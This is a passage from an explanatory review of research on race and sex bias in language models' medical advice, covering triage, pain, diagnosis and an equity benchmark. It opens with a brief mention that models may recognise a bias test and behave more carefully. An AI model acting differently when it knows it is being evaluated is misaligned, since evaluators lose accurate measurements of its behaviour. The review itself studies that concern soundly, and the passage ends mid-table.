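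In all these experiments, a model may recognise that it is being tested for bias and behave more carefully. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications with names associated with different races, then asked what the request was for. The models described it as a test of bias 89 percent of the time, and they gave all four applicants the same rank every time. When the models saw only one application, they never described it as a test of bias, so recognition is unlikely to explain the tiny difference in the ratings.

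A more serious problem is that a model may not connect a name with a race at all. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four cues to a user's race: a stated label, a first name, African American English and an earlier conversation with a real Black or white user. They sent Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 a total of 14.8 million prompts asking for advice about health, salaries and the law. In the health prompts, a user described symptoms and asked whether to get medical care.

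When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99 percent of the time from a label, but only 9 to 36 percent of the time from a name, depending on the list of names. It identified them about 10 percent of the time from dialect and less than 2 percent of the time from an earlier conversation. Llama did even worse with names. If a model's answers don't differ between names, it may therefore be treating Black and white patients alike, or it may have failed to identify which patients are Black. Vohra and Ravikiran didn't measure how well their models recognised race from the names.

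The four cues also led to conflicting conclusions. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, Black users did better than white users with one cue and worse with another, by more than chance would explain. At least two of those eight involved health advice. Roughly a third of the time, the direction of bias found with a single cue differed from the direction found with most of the others.

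OLMo never guessed that a user was Black from African American English, yet dialect changed its answers more than the other two models' answers, so it must have been responding to the wording itself. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) didn't test race in *Sense and Sensitivity*, but they found that changing a patient's tone affected several models' triage answers more than changing the patient's gender did, while physicians' answers stayed nearly the same.

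If Black patients are more likely to write in a way that changes a model's advice, they will get different advice even if the model does not infer their race. An experiment that changes only the patient's race label will miss this difference.

### Why the results disagree

| Study | What changed | Effect of race | Was noise measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young and Matthews | Label or name | Pain ratings within 1 point; most opioid differences within 10 percentage points | Yes, for every configuration |
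| Omar and colleagues | Label | Fewer than 2 extra urgent ratings per 100 Black patients | In the 2025 version, but only for averages |
| Xiao and colleagues | Label and a written background | 14.9 to 29.1 percentage points lower accuracy for Black patients | No repeat runs reported |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Name | Priority rating 0.003 points higher for Black names | No |
| Tonneau and colleagues | Label, name, dialect or earlier conversation | Direction depends on the cue | Three runs for two of the three models |

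For race alone, the pain audit and the emergency experiment hardly conflict. Omar's team found an effect on urgency of less than two percentage points, and an effect that small would have been undetectable in the pain audit's opioid decisions. In both studies, Black patients tended to receive more care in the few cases where a difference was detectable. The emergency experiment's headline results seem much more alarming mainly because they include homelessness and sexuality, which the pain audit didn't test.

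The results also depend on the comparison patient. Omar's team compared each labelled patient with one who had no label, whereas Young and Matthews compared every patient with a white man. If mentioning any personal characteristic makes a model more cautious, it will treat every labelled patient as more urgent than the unlabelled one. Comparing patients labelled Black with patients labelled white removes that effect.

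Some questions also leave more room for bias than others. The details of a case largely indicate how much pain a patient is in, and they accounted for at least 79 percent of the variation in each model's Q-Pain ratings. Symptoms often don't make clear whether someone in an emergency department needs a mental health assessment, so a label describing the patient can influence the answer more.

The evidence is mixed on whether newer models are less biased. The differences in GPT-2 and GPT-3 didn't reappear in the pain audit, but GPT-5 did no better than its predecessors on Omar's emergency cases. The two lines of research used different cases and labels, so neither can show whether models improved or the test became easier.

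How much a patient's race changes a model's answers also depends on the type of bias. Race clearly changed some models' kidney estimates, perhaps because a model can learn the race multiplier as part of a formula. Prejudice about pain appears in medical writing as scattered attitudes and unequal decisions, which may be harder for a model to learn or easier for developers to remove through training.

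## Experiments that change only the patient's sex

Changing only a patient's sex can alter a model's advice far more than changing only their race. In the most extreme result, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the emergency department for a 25-year-old man with a headache in 97 percent of runs, and for a 25-year-old woman in 7 percent. In other tests, including the pain audit of 17 models, the patient's sex made almost no difference.

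Results for sex are harder to interpret than results for race, because sex is more often a sound reason for a different answer. A difference in answers is justified only if good evidence shows that a disease is more likely, runs a different course or needs different treatment in one sex, and if the model adjusts by roughly the right amount. A model can start from a true difference between the sexes and still give worse advice, and counting changed answers won't reveal this.

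### Which sex a model assumes

*Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from 2025 or earlier: ChatGPT (running GPT-4o mini), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model. The study used 50 clinician-written vignettes in which the patient's sex should not affect the first steps of diagnosis. Each model answered every prompt ten times at each of three temperatures.

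In one experiment, the researchers removed every sign of the patient's sex and told each model to answer "male" or "female". At the middle temperature, 0.5, ChatGPT chose "female" 70 percent of the time, DeepSeek 61 percent, Claude 59 percent and Gemini 37 percent. The published margins of error, about 4 points either way, are calculated as if the ten answers about each patient were independent. If those ten answers mostly agreed, the effective sample is about 50 patients, and Claude's 59 percent could be anywhere from about 45 to 73 percent. ChatGPT's skew toward "female" would still be distinguishable from an even split after that correction, but Claude's and DeepSeek's would not.

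All four models labelled every psychiatry, rheumatology and haematology patient female and every cardiology and urology patient male. The paper's discussion section describes cardiology patients as often labelled female, which contradicts its results. Three of the models also labelled lung patients male at least 95 percent of the time, while Claude did so 55 percent of the time. But the 50 vignettes covered 44 specialties, so a 100 percent result may come from only one or two patients, each judged ten times.

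Tsintsiper and colleagues argue that real differences in prevalence can't explain the psychiatry result, because depression and anxiety are only about 1.5 to 2 times as common in women. But they could, because a model forced to choose one sex is right most often if it always picks the more common one. If 60 percent of patients are women, a model that always answers "female" is right 60 percent of the time, while one that answers "female" 60 percent of the time is right only 52 percent of the time. The experiment therefore shows which sex a model associates with a specialty, but not how strongly.

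Patients invented by a model give better evidence that it exaggerates how often patients are men. In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* (Krieger, Hameed and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 wrote 1,000 cases of heart failure, and 90 percent of the patients were men. About half of real heart failure patients are men, so neither sex was the more likely choice. In heart attack cases written by the newer GPT-4o, 93 percent of the patients were men, compared with about 61 percent in reality.

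When Tsintsiper and colleagues let the models abstain, the models mostly stopped guessing. ChatGPT abstained every time. At temperature 0.5, Claude abstained in 84 percent of answers, Gemini in 80 percent and DeepSeek in 58 percent. The remaining guesses were also much less skewed. Gemini, which had chosen "male" more often, now chose each sex in 10 percent of answers, and DeepSeek chose "female" in 22 percent and "male" in 20 percent. Only Claude still clearly favored one sex, choosing "female" in 12 percent of answers and "male" in 4 percent. Many of the original labels therefore seem to have been guesses that the models made because the prompt required an answer.

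A model may be able to guess a patient's sex from other details when the patient doesn't state it. *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues, 2026) gave nine open models gender-neutral descriptions of social details, such as job, marital status and smoking, from 958 French hospital records. The models guessed each patient's gender on a seven-point scale with "uncertain" in the middle. Most associated manual workers with men, and office and service employees and homemakers with women. Llama 3.1 8B confidently guessed "male" for most patients, although 48 percent were women. Two Qwen models mostly stayed near the middle of the scale. Three medical models were slightly more skewed than the general models they were adapted from.

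A wrong guess does harm only if it affects the medical answer. Ngo and colleagues give one example in which the record said the patient was male but the model still suggested a menstrual problem. They didn't measure how often this happens.

### How many lists of diagnoses differ

Tsintsiper and colleagues also asked the models to list the five most likely diagnoses for a male and a female version of each vignette. They merged the ten repeats for each version into one list by taking the diagnoses with the best median ranks. At temperature 0.5, the male and female lists differed by at least one diagnosis in 58 percent of pairs for DeepSeek and Gemini, 66 percent for Claude and 78 percent for ChatGPT.

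Most of those lists still had a lot in common. The researchers measured overlap with Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of diagnoses on both lists by the number of different diagnoses on either. Say a breathless man gets asthma, pneumonia, pulmonary embolism, heart failure and bronchitis, and the woman gets the same list with a panic attack in place of bronchitis. They share four diagnoses, and the two lists name six between them, so the score is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. If two diagnoses differed, it would be 3 ÷ 7, or 0.43. (The paper's own example gives 4 ÷ 5, or 0.80, which two full lists of five can't produce.)

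At temperature 0.5, the average scores ranged from 0.66 for ChatGPT to 0.78 for Gemini. These averages include lists with identical contents, which score 1. Without them, the averages were about 0.55 to 0.62, so lists that differed typically did so in one or two of the five diagnoses.

The larger problem is that the paper reports no comparison between two lists for the same sex, so we can't tell how much of the 58 to 78 percent is noise. If each of the five diagnoses on a list had a 16 percent chance of changing at random, 58 percent of lists would differ even if the model ignored sex. Merging ten repeats should reduce this noise, but it won't remove it when several diagnoses are about equally likely to come fifth.

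The effect of temperature also suggests that part of the result is noise. When the researchers raised the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0, the share of lists that differed rose from 62 to 90 percent for ChatGPT and from 54 to 80 percent for Claude. More than half of the lists differed even at 0.2, so sex may also have a real effect. Splitting each set of ten repeats into two groups of five and comparing the groups would help to separate that effect from noise.

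The results also don't show whether women got worse lists. Tsintsiper and colleagues counted the differences without reporting which diagnoses changed, and they treated two names as the same diagnosis only if they meant exactly the same thing. A more specific term for much the same illness could therefore count as a sex difference.

### The same headache, different urgency

*Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) examines one case in detail. The patient has had a constant headache for two weeks that painkillers don't relieve, with blurred vision, nausea most mornings and spots before the eyes. These symptoms suggest raised pressure inside the skull, which needs urgent investigation whatever the cause.

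Wong added a sentence that described the patient as a man or a woman aged 25, 38 or 65, which made six versions. A seventh version gave the age as 38 but no gender. Three models each answered every version 30 times, for 630 answers in all. They had to name a diagnosis, rate the severity and choose between the emergency department, a doctor's appointment and self-care. The table shows how often they chose the emergency department.

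| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23% | 97% | 67% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Man, 38 | 33% | 100% | 93% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73% |
| Gender not stated, 38 | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

Random variation between runs can't plausibly explain the gap at 25, where Claude sent the man to the emergency department in 29 of 30 runs and the woman in two. But all 630 answers concern one message, so the experiment can't show how common such gaps are with other symptoms, or with the same symptoms described differently.

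For young women, models favoured idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH), in which pressure in the skull rises without a tumour or other visible cause. IIH is five to nine times as common in women as in men and mostly affects women of childbearing age. Gemini named it in all 60 answers about women aged 25 and 38, but in only 8 of 30 answers about 38-year-old men. For most of those men it named raised pressure in general, and it always mentioned a possible mass, such as a tumour. Wong calls this diagnostic substitution, meaning that the model settles on the typically female diagnosis and then treats the case as less urgent.

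The data fit that account only partly. Gemini also named IIH for 77 percent of the 25-year-old men, and it mentioned a mass for 87 percent of the women that age and 97 percent of the men. Claude named IIH for every 25-year-old of either sex, but also listed a mass for 97 percent of the men. GPT-5.4-mini named IIH for 67 percent of the women and 53 percent of the men, and mentioned a mass for none of the women and a third of the men. In Claude and GPT-5.4-mini, listing a mass seems to matter more than naming IIH. Claude named IIH for 87 percent of 38-year-old women and still sent every one to the emergency department, so naming IIH doesn't lower urgency by itself. Stating the same diagnosis in the prompt for both sexes would show whether any gap remains.

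Some of the difference in diagnosis is justified. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that in a year tumours cause these symptoms in 10 young men and 10 young women, IIH causes them in 10 young men and 70 young women, and nothing else causes them. A young man with the symptoms then has a 50 percent chance of having a tumour, and a young woman has a 12.5 percent chance. A model is right to put IIH first for her and to rank a tumour lower than it would for him.

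This doesn't justify the difference in urgency. IIH can permanently destroy a patient's sight, so all 80 women and all 20 men have a dangerous condition. The tumours are equally common in both sexes. If a model sends 7 percent of the women and 97 percent of the men to the emergency department, it sends nearly all the men with tumours but fewer than one in ten of the women with them.

Wong didn't ask clinicians which referral rate was right. Many of the answers that recommended a doctor's appointment for a woman also recommended urgent or prompt assessment. A same-day appointment with an eye examination and a scan might be safe, but a routine appointment in three weeks would not be.

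### Heart disease and anxiety

Doctors have a history of attributing women's heart symptoms to anxiety, so Krieger and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o does the same. They made a male and a female version of each of 50 real hospital notes about patients with heart and blood vessel disease, and had the model list ten likely diagnoses 100 times per version. They then compared how high the patient's actual diagnosis ranked in the male and female versions.

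Sex made a significant difference in 11 of the 50 cases. GPT-4o ranked the right diagnosis lower for the woman in eight of them and higher in three. Noise is less likely to explain these results than those from the comparison of merged lists, because the researchers ran each version 100 times. They also corrected for multiple comparisons.

The difference between the sexes varies widely. An abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery, had an average rank of 6.2 for the man and 9.1 for the woman. For one case of coronary artery disease the ranks were 3.03 and 3.06, which would make no difference to a patient. For one type of heart attack they were 10.5 and 10.9 on a list of ten, so the model seems to have usually missed it in both sexes.

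Aneurysms of this kind are much more common in men, which is some reason to rank them lower in a woman. All three cases that favoured women involved blood clots in the legs or lungs. GPT-4o may therefore have been adjusting for its estimate of how common each disease is in each sex. Even a justified adjustment has a drawback here, because doctors can easily overlook a disease in the sex that gets it less often.

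GPT-4o ranked anxiety or panic disorder higher for the woman in four of the 11 affected cases, which is harder to defend. In a case of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, anxiety's average rank was 6.5 for the woman and 8.1 for the man. But the model still put atrial fibrillation first in most runs for both, so anxiety hadn't displaced the right answer. Krieger and colleagues looked for this effect only in the cases where accuracy already differed, so how often it occurs across all 50 cases is unknown. GPT-4o is also several generations old.

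### Emergency triage: random and one-sided changes

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) ran a much larger experiment, using records of real emergency visits to a Boston hospital. Each case included the patient's age, complaint, vital signs and medication. They copied each case with the opposite gender and a new first name that suited the patient's race. Five models rated 9,346 of these pairs at temperature zero, using the five-level scale with which US nurses commonly sort patients, from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent).

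Flip rates ranged from 9.9 to 43.8 percent. The next two columns, calculated from the published flip rates and ratios, split the flips by which patient got the less urgent rating.

| Model | Flip rate | Woman rated less urgent | Man rated less urgent | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 2.15 (1.90–2.44) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 1.34 (1.19–1.52) |
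| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 1.11 (0.98–1.27) |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% | 0.92 (0.82–1.03) |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | 0.92 (0.87–0.98) |

DeepSeek and Gemini under-triaged women relative to men. GPT-4.1 Nano and Mistral did not clearly favour either sex. Nemotron changed its rating by far the most often and slightly favoured women. Its gap of 1.8 percentage points against men is about as large as Gemini's 1.7 points against women, but Gemini's ratio looks worse because Gemini changed fewer ratings overall.

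Young and Matthews conclude that all five models respond to gender more than chance would explain. They measured the noise floor directly only for Gemini, on a different server from the main test, and 2 of 499 repeated cases changed (0.4 percent). Another of their tests gives a rough noise floor for every model. They removed the patient's name, age and gender, which should have made the two prompts in each pair identical. The models' ratings still differed in 0.5 percent of pairs for Gemini, 4.8 percent for GPT-4.1 Nano, 11.9 percent for DeepSeek, 13.5 percent for Mistral and 63.5 percent for Nemotron.

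The flip rate is therefore no evidence that the patient's gender affected the answers of DeepSeek, Mistral or Nemotron. DeepSeek's answer changed about as often on repeats of the same case as it did when the patient's gender changed, and Nemotron's changed more often on repeats. A hospital shouldn't use a model that unstable for triage, whether or not it is biased.

DeepSeek's flip rate was 12.0 percent, almost the same as the 11.9 percent noise floor. Comparing only these rates would miss the clearest bias in the study, which is in the direction of the changes. With the identifying details present, women got the less urgent rating more than twice as often as men. The changes disadvantaged men and women equally once those details were removed.

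The bias was strongest for chest pain. DeepSeek's rating changed with the patient's sex in 101 chest pain cases, and the woman got the less urgent rating in 91 of them. In Gemini's chest pain cases, the woman got the less urgent rating 4.8 times as often as the man. For psychiatric complaints, the ratios were only 1.45 for DeepSeek and 1.2 for Gemini, though the researchers had expected those to be among the largest.

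Lower rates of heart disease in women probably don't justify this. The sex difference in heart disease is widest among younger adults, so a model that followed the real risks should treat men and women more alike as they age. Gemini's ratio across all complaints instead rose with age, from 0.91 for patients under 45 to 1.66 for those aged 45 to 64 and 2.13 for older patients. DeepSeek's ratio peaked at 2.90 among patients aged 45 to 64. In real emergency departments, by contrast, the women at greatest risk of a missed heart problem were under 55. In the headache experiment, the gap closed by age 65 rather than widening, so an audit limited to one age group could miss either problem.

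DeepSeek's ratio also varied by race, from 1.92 for Black patients to 2.79 for Hispanic patients, but Young and Matthews give no margins of error for these subgroups.

The researchers also tried to separate the effect of the name from that of the stated gender. Changing only the gender gave DeepSeek a ratio of 1.57, while changing the name to another of the same gender and race gave 1.02, so the stated gender accounts for much of its bias. The results for Gemini are less trustworthy. On the second server, 18 to 19 percent of its ratings changed whether the researchers altered the gender or the name, even though the complaint and vital signs stayed the same. On the original server, changing both name and gender had altered only 11.7 percent. A difference between the servers would explain this more simply than an interaction between names and gender.

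A less urgent rating for the woman may be correct. The nurses' original ratings can't be used to check this, because they may be biased. Young and Matthews therefore looked at which patients were later admitted or transferred, or died. Among patients whom DeepSeek put at the same level, the rates of these outcomes for men and women differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Yet DeepSeek had the strongest bias against women of the models tested, and a hospital that checked only these rates would have missed it.

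Researchers can also use this method to study human bias. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) trains a model to predict the scores that emergency staff gave, swaps the patients' sex and compares the predictions. A gap between them suggests bias in the staff's decisions. In related work on more than 150,000 admissions in Bordeaux, Guerra-Adames and colleagues found that patients presented as female got a less severe score about 2.1 percent more often. Young and Matthews cite this work and call their own effects much larger, but they are comparing ratios with a difference. If the French figure is in percentage points, the matching figures are 1.7 for Gemini and 4.4 for DeepSeek.

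### Pronouns, and models told that they are men or women

Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested in *MEDEQUALQA* whether a patient's pronoun, a subtler cue than a stated sex, changes a model's reasoning even when the diagnosis stays the same. They took 2,000 medical questions and made versions with the original pronouns, with "he" and "she" swapped, and with "they". They also made copies that each left out one important symptom or condition, for a total of about 69,000 items, and had GPT-4.1 answer them all.

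The researchers scored how close in meaning the explanations were, with 1 indicating the same meaning. The scores averaged 0.844 between the original and swapped versions, 0.847 between the swapped and "they" versions, and 0.856 between the "they" and original versions. The researchers then read 200 pairs from near the bottom 5 percent of each comparison. In some pairs, GPT-4.1 had given weight to a different symptom, reordered the possible diagnoses, or added or dropped a test or treatment. Other pairs differed only in tone.

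These scores can't show that pronouns caused the differences, because Ghosh and colleagues report no score for two answers to an identical question. A model rarely words an explanation the same way twice, so those two answers might also score about 0.85. The three averages are so close that swapping "he" and "she" seems to change the answers little more than using "they" does. The pairs with an omitted test deserve attention only if tests are omitted more often for one pronoun than for another.

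Liu, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare*, varied the doctor's gender instead of the patient's. They told six models to act as a female doctor, a male doctor or a doctor of unspecified gender, and gave them 117 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In 91 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the model, all three doctors were right or all three were wrong. This is a loose measure of consistency, since three different wrong answers would count as consistent.

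The models were less consistent when they had to judge whether the patient's gender was relevant to the diagnosis. All three versions of GPT-4.1 agreed in more than 90 percent of cases, compared with 81 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 59 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Some of this disagreement may be noise, but Llama also called the patient's gender relevant more often when acting as a man.

The differences within a single specialty are too small to interpret. In cardiology, Llama judged gender relevant in 30.8 percent of cases when playing a man and 23.1 percent when playing a woman, which is consistent with four and three cases out of 13. The broader result still matters for fair answers, because a model can't reliably use a patient's sex when, and only when, it is relevant if its judgement of relevance depends on the role it is playing.

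### Psychiatric diagnosis

Psychiatric diagnosis, like the assessment of pain, leaves room for bias. In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much this affects models' diagnoses. They wrote 1,152 vignettes, half describing clear-cut anorexia and half describing similar symptoms more vaguely, and varied the patient's gender, race, age, income, English and place of residence. Ten configurations from five model families diagnosed each vignette.

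When the case was clear, the models diagnosed anorexia almost every time, whoever the patient was. When it was vague, they diagnosed it in 24 percent of cases on average, and the patient's identity had a large effect. Women's odds of an anorexia diagnosis were 0.43 times men's. If the vague cases had equal numbers of men and women, the models would have diagnosed anorexia in roughly 16 percent of the women and 31 percent of the men.

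The direction of this bias is surprising because anorexia is much more common in women, and doctors are known for missing it in men. The models may have overcorrected for the stereotype that anorexia is a women's illness, or they may have attributed a woman's low mood and poor appetite to depression. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but it shows that researchers can't assume a model will have the same bias as doctors.

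Race had even larger effects in the vague cases. Compared with white patients, Black patients had 6.1 times the odds of a major depression diagnosis and Latino patients 9.6 times, while Asian patients had 2.9 times the odds of an anorexia diagnosis. By contrast, race labels had small effects on pain treatment and emergency urgency. Because a vague case has no single right answer, some of the changes in diagnosis were from one defensible answer to another.

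Pendse and colleagues covered a wider range of psychiatric disorders. Between October 2023 and June 2025, they gave six models 97 training cases based on the standard US diagnostic manual, and changed names, pronouns and descriptions to represent 39 demographic groups. GPT-4o, the most accurate model, gave at least one correct diagnosis in 82.8 percent of cases but added a wrong one in 70.3 percent. It was more accurate for women and less accurate for non-binary patients. Its overall accuracy didn't differ significantly by race, but it diagnosed antisocial behaviour only in patients of colour and used words such as "disruptive" more often for Black men.

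### Endometriosis and bipolar disorder remain untested

None of these experiments directly tests whether a model misses endometriosis, or whether it mistakes bipolar disorder for another condition more often in women. The method excludes endometriosis because changing the patient's sex in a case of pelvic pain and heavy periods produces a case that makes no medical sense. Tsintsiper and colleagues chose cases in which sex shouldn't matter, and Young and Matthews excluded pregnancy-related visits and left ovarian and cervical complaints out of their pairs.

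A test for endometriosis would have to keep the patient female and change something else. Researchers could vary her race, to see whether the model repeats the old belief that the disease is rare in Black women. They could also vary her age, since many women's symptoms begin in their teens, or add a line saying that an earlier doctor had called her pain normal. They would record whether the model lists endometriosis as a possible diagnosis, how soon it suggests seeing a doctor, and whether it treats a normal scan as ruling the disease out.

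Bipolar disorder would suit the existing method, because men and women get it at nearly the same rate. The psychiatric audit by Pendse and colleagues gives accuracy for all disorders together, so it can't show which patients with bipolar disorder received the wrong label. A direct test would need matched male and female versions of at least three cases: depression with a past episode of hypomania, depression without one, and borderline personality disorder. The last two are needed because a model that diagnoses everyone as bipolar would do well on the first alone, and studies of human patients have found both missed and false diagnoses of bipolar disorder.

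Answers should also differ by sex when a patient becomes depressed soon after a baby is born. The model should be quicker to ask the mother than the father about past mania. A model that treated both parents identically would have a flip rate of zero but would give the mother worse advice.

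## Benchmarks that score written answers for equity

A paired-patient experiment can't detect an omission that a model makes for everyone, such as never mentioning fibroids to any woman with heavy periods. Someone has to read the answer and check whether it includes the relevant fact. In a rubric benchmark, researchers do this for many answers by giving each model a fixed set of questions and scoring its written answers against a list of criteria.

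The most direct attempt to score written answers for equity is WHBench, which Maurya and colleagues published in April 2026. The 22 models tested did far better at avoiding biased language than at mentioning a patient's social circumstances. The results don't show how often leaving out those circumstances was a mistake, because the criterion for mentioning them also applied to answers to narrow factual questions.

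### How WHBench scores an answer

The 47 questions cover ten topics, from fertility and contraception to bone health. Each targets one likely mistake, such as quoting an outdated guideline or the wrong dose. Four to six clinicians independently answered each question. In March 2026 the researchers put every question to every model three times. They told the models to answer as a board-certified physician and gave them no outside sources. They could score 3,100 of the 3,102 attempts.

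The main judge was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It received the question, the clinicians' answers, the mistake the question targets and a checklist written for that question, but not the name of the model it was judging. It marked that model's answer on 23 criteria, giving a "fail" on each one unless the answer clearly met the requirement.

An answer gains points for each criterion it passes and loses points for each one it fails. The "swing" in the table is the difference between the two.

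| Criterion | If passed | If failed | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends nothing unsafe | +6 | −5 | 11 |
| Reaches the right main conclusion | +6 | −3 | 9 |
| Gets doses right | +4 | −3 | 7 |
| Avoids biased language | +3 | −3 | 6 |
| Takes social determinants into account | +3 | −2 | 5 |

Social determinants are the conditions of a person's life that affect health, such as income, insurance, housing and discrimination. Only the last two rows list criteria for equity.

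Across all 23 criteria, the total can range from −58 to +92. The researchers convert it to a percentage:

score = (total + 58) ÷ 150 × 100

An answer counts as correct if it scores 80 percent or more, partially correct from 45 percent up to 80, and incorrect below 45. An answer that fails both equity criteria and passes everything else has a total of 92 − 11 = 81. Its score is (81 + 58) ÷ 150, or 92.7 percent, so it still counts as correct.

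Equity has little influence on a model's ranking. The two equity criteria together carry as much weight as the single criterion on unsafe recommendations. A model that went from ignoring social determinants in every answer to addressing them in every answer would gain at most 3.3 percentage points, while the margin of error on the top model's score is about 2.4 points either way.

A low weight is defensible for many of the questions, since a wrong dose can do more immediate harm than failing to mention insurance. But the weight is the same for every question. An answer about bone scans loses five points for ignoring social determinants, and so does an answer about why endometriosis takes so long to diagnose, even though social determinants are nearly the whole subject there. The endometriosis answer would probably lose points for completeness too, but readers couldn't tell why from the overall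 score.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 72.1 percent, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 67.1 percent and GPT-5.4 at 66.8 percent. Only 35.5 percent of Opus's answers counted as correct. The scores reflect the models available in spring 2026, and their developers have since released newer ones.

### The four equity questions

The paper summarizes each of the four equity questions in one line, and a separate data release contains the full wording and the clinicians' answers. The first three cover the racial disparity in fibroids and what it means for care, the systemic causes of late endometriosis diagnosis, and sex differences in bipolar disorder and its misdiagnosis. The researchers gave their highest difficulty rating to these three and only one other question in the whole set. The fourth equity question is about a young patient who repeatedly uses emergency contraception.

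Judging by these descriptions, the first three are directly about the disparity, and a model asked about the racial gap in fibroids can hardly leave it out. Such questions are useful for testing whether a model can state and explain the facts correctly, since it may have learned the false claim that endometriosis is rare in Black women. But they don't test whether the model would mention fibroids when a Black woman describes only heavy bleeding, which is the more common situation and the one in which an equity omission does harm.

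The question about emergency contraception comes closer. A poor answer might lecture the patient or just list more reliable methods. A better one would discuss possible reasons she keeps needing it, such as being unable to afford a clinic visit or having a partner who interferes with her contraception.

One other question states the patient's race, asking what a 36-year-old Black woman with obesity and a low egg reserve can expect from freezing her eggs. WHBench classes it as a test for missing information, so whether a poor answer counts as an equity failure or an incomplete answer depends partly on how the benchmark labels the question.

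Maurya and colleagues don't report separate scores for the four questions. The closest figures are the topic averages, which are a poor substitute because they include other questions. The bipolar question is one of two on mental health, where Opus averaged 73.3 percent and GPT-5.4 averaged 55.9 percent. The endometriosis question is one of four on that disease, where Opus averaged 63.0 percent and GPT-5.4 averaged 56.1 percent. The emergency contraception question is one of five on contraception, the hardest topic for the models overall. The fibroid question is one of ten on fertility, so that topic's average shows little about how the models answered it.

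A separate equity score for each model would also be unreliable, because it would in effect rest on four answers. Each model answered each of the four questions three times at temperature zero, so its three answers to a question were probably very similar.

### Polite but silent about circumstances

Maurya and colleagues report pass rates for the two equity criteria across all the questions. Depending on the model, 78.0 to 92.9 percent of answers met the criterion for avoiding biased language. Only 0.7 to 19.1 percent met the one for social determinants, the lowest rates for any of the 23 criteria. Each model gave about 141 answers, so the worst model met the social determinants criterion once and the best 27 times.

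Wang, Liu and colleagues found a similar combination in answers about childhood obesity, which contained no stigmatising language but seldom mentioned that risk varies between groups. Developers have good reason to train models to avoid offensive wording, and human raters can easily spot it, but a missing sentence about access to a specialist is much harder to notice.

Every criterion starts at "fail", so an answer could fail the one for biased language without containing anything biased, if the judge didn't find its wording clearly inclusive. The failure rates of 7 to 22 percent therefore don't measure how often models write something prejudiced.

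The rates for social determinants are harder to interpret because many of the questions are narrow. One asks for the criteria for diagnosing polycystic ovary syndrome. Others ask whether laptop heat affects a woman's fertility, or how vaginal pH changes with age. A good answer to these could reasonably not mention income or discrimination. Yet the judge must have applied the criterion to them, since a pass rate of 0.7 percent isn't possible with only 12 answers, from four questions asked three times each.

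The pass rate doesn't show whether a model discussed social determinants in the answers where they mattered. A model that judged relevance perfectly, discussing them in its answers to all four equity questions and nowhere else, would pass in 4 of 47 cases, or 8.5 percent, which is within the published range. A model could get the same score by mentioning insurance in a few unrelated answers and missing all four equity questions.

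The worst model passed the criterion once in about 141 answers, 12 of which were to the equity questions. It must therefore have failed at least 11 of those 12, or 10 if one of the two unscored attempts was among them. If the judge was right, this is a real omission, because the questions were about the disparity itself. The same reasoning applies, less strongly, to any model with a pass rate well below 8.5 percent.

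The rubric also seems inconsistent about criteria that don't apply to a question. Between 88.7 and 100 percent of answers passed on recognising urgency, although few of the questions describe an emergency. Either the judge passed answers where urgency didn't arise, or the models added warnings everywhere because the prompt told them to flag urgent conditions. Neither explanation applies to social determinants. The prompt called for doses, guidelines, levels of certainty and warnings, but never mentioned cost or access. It also told the models not to ask questions, so they couldn't find out whether a patient had insurance.

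Maurya and colleagues don't report how the clinicians' own answers scored, which would be a useful check. Those answers averaged 94 words, while models typically wrote 200 to 500, so the clinicians probably seldom mentioned social determinants. If practising doctors also pass 10 percent of the time, the criterion requires something that doctors don't do in a brief reply. It could still be a fair requirement, but failing it would not show a weakness specific to models.

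A developer could also easily meet the criterion without helping anyone by adding a stock sentence about cost and access to every answer, which might raise the pass rate to nearly 100 percent. A better criterion would apply only where the clinicians had agreed that a particular barrier or disparity should change the advice, and would specify the fact that the answer must contain.

### How far two judges agree

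GPT-5.4 also scored the answers, so the researchers could compare the two judges. They gave the same verdict on equity 91.7 percent of the time, the highest rate reported for any category. But equity had the lowest agreement by a second measure, kappa.

Kappa corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 if the judges always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. The correction for chance matters most when one verdict is very common. If two judges each fail 95 percent of answers at random, without reading them, they will both fail 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 percent of answers and both pass 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent, so they will agree on 90.5 percent.

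The real judges did only slightly better than that. The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures.

| Category | Judges agreed | Kappa | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 85.7% | 0.641 | 60% |
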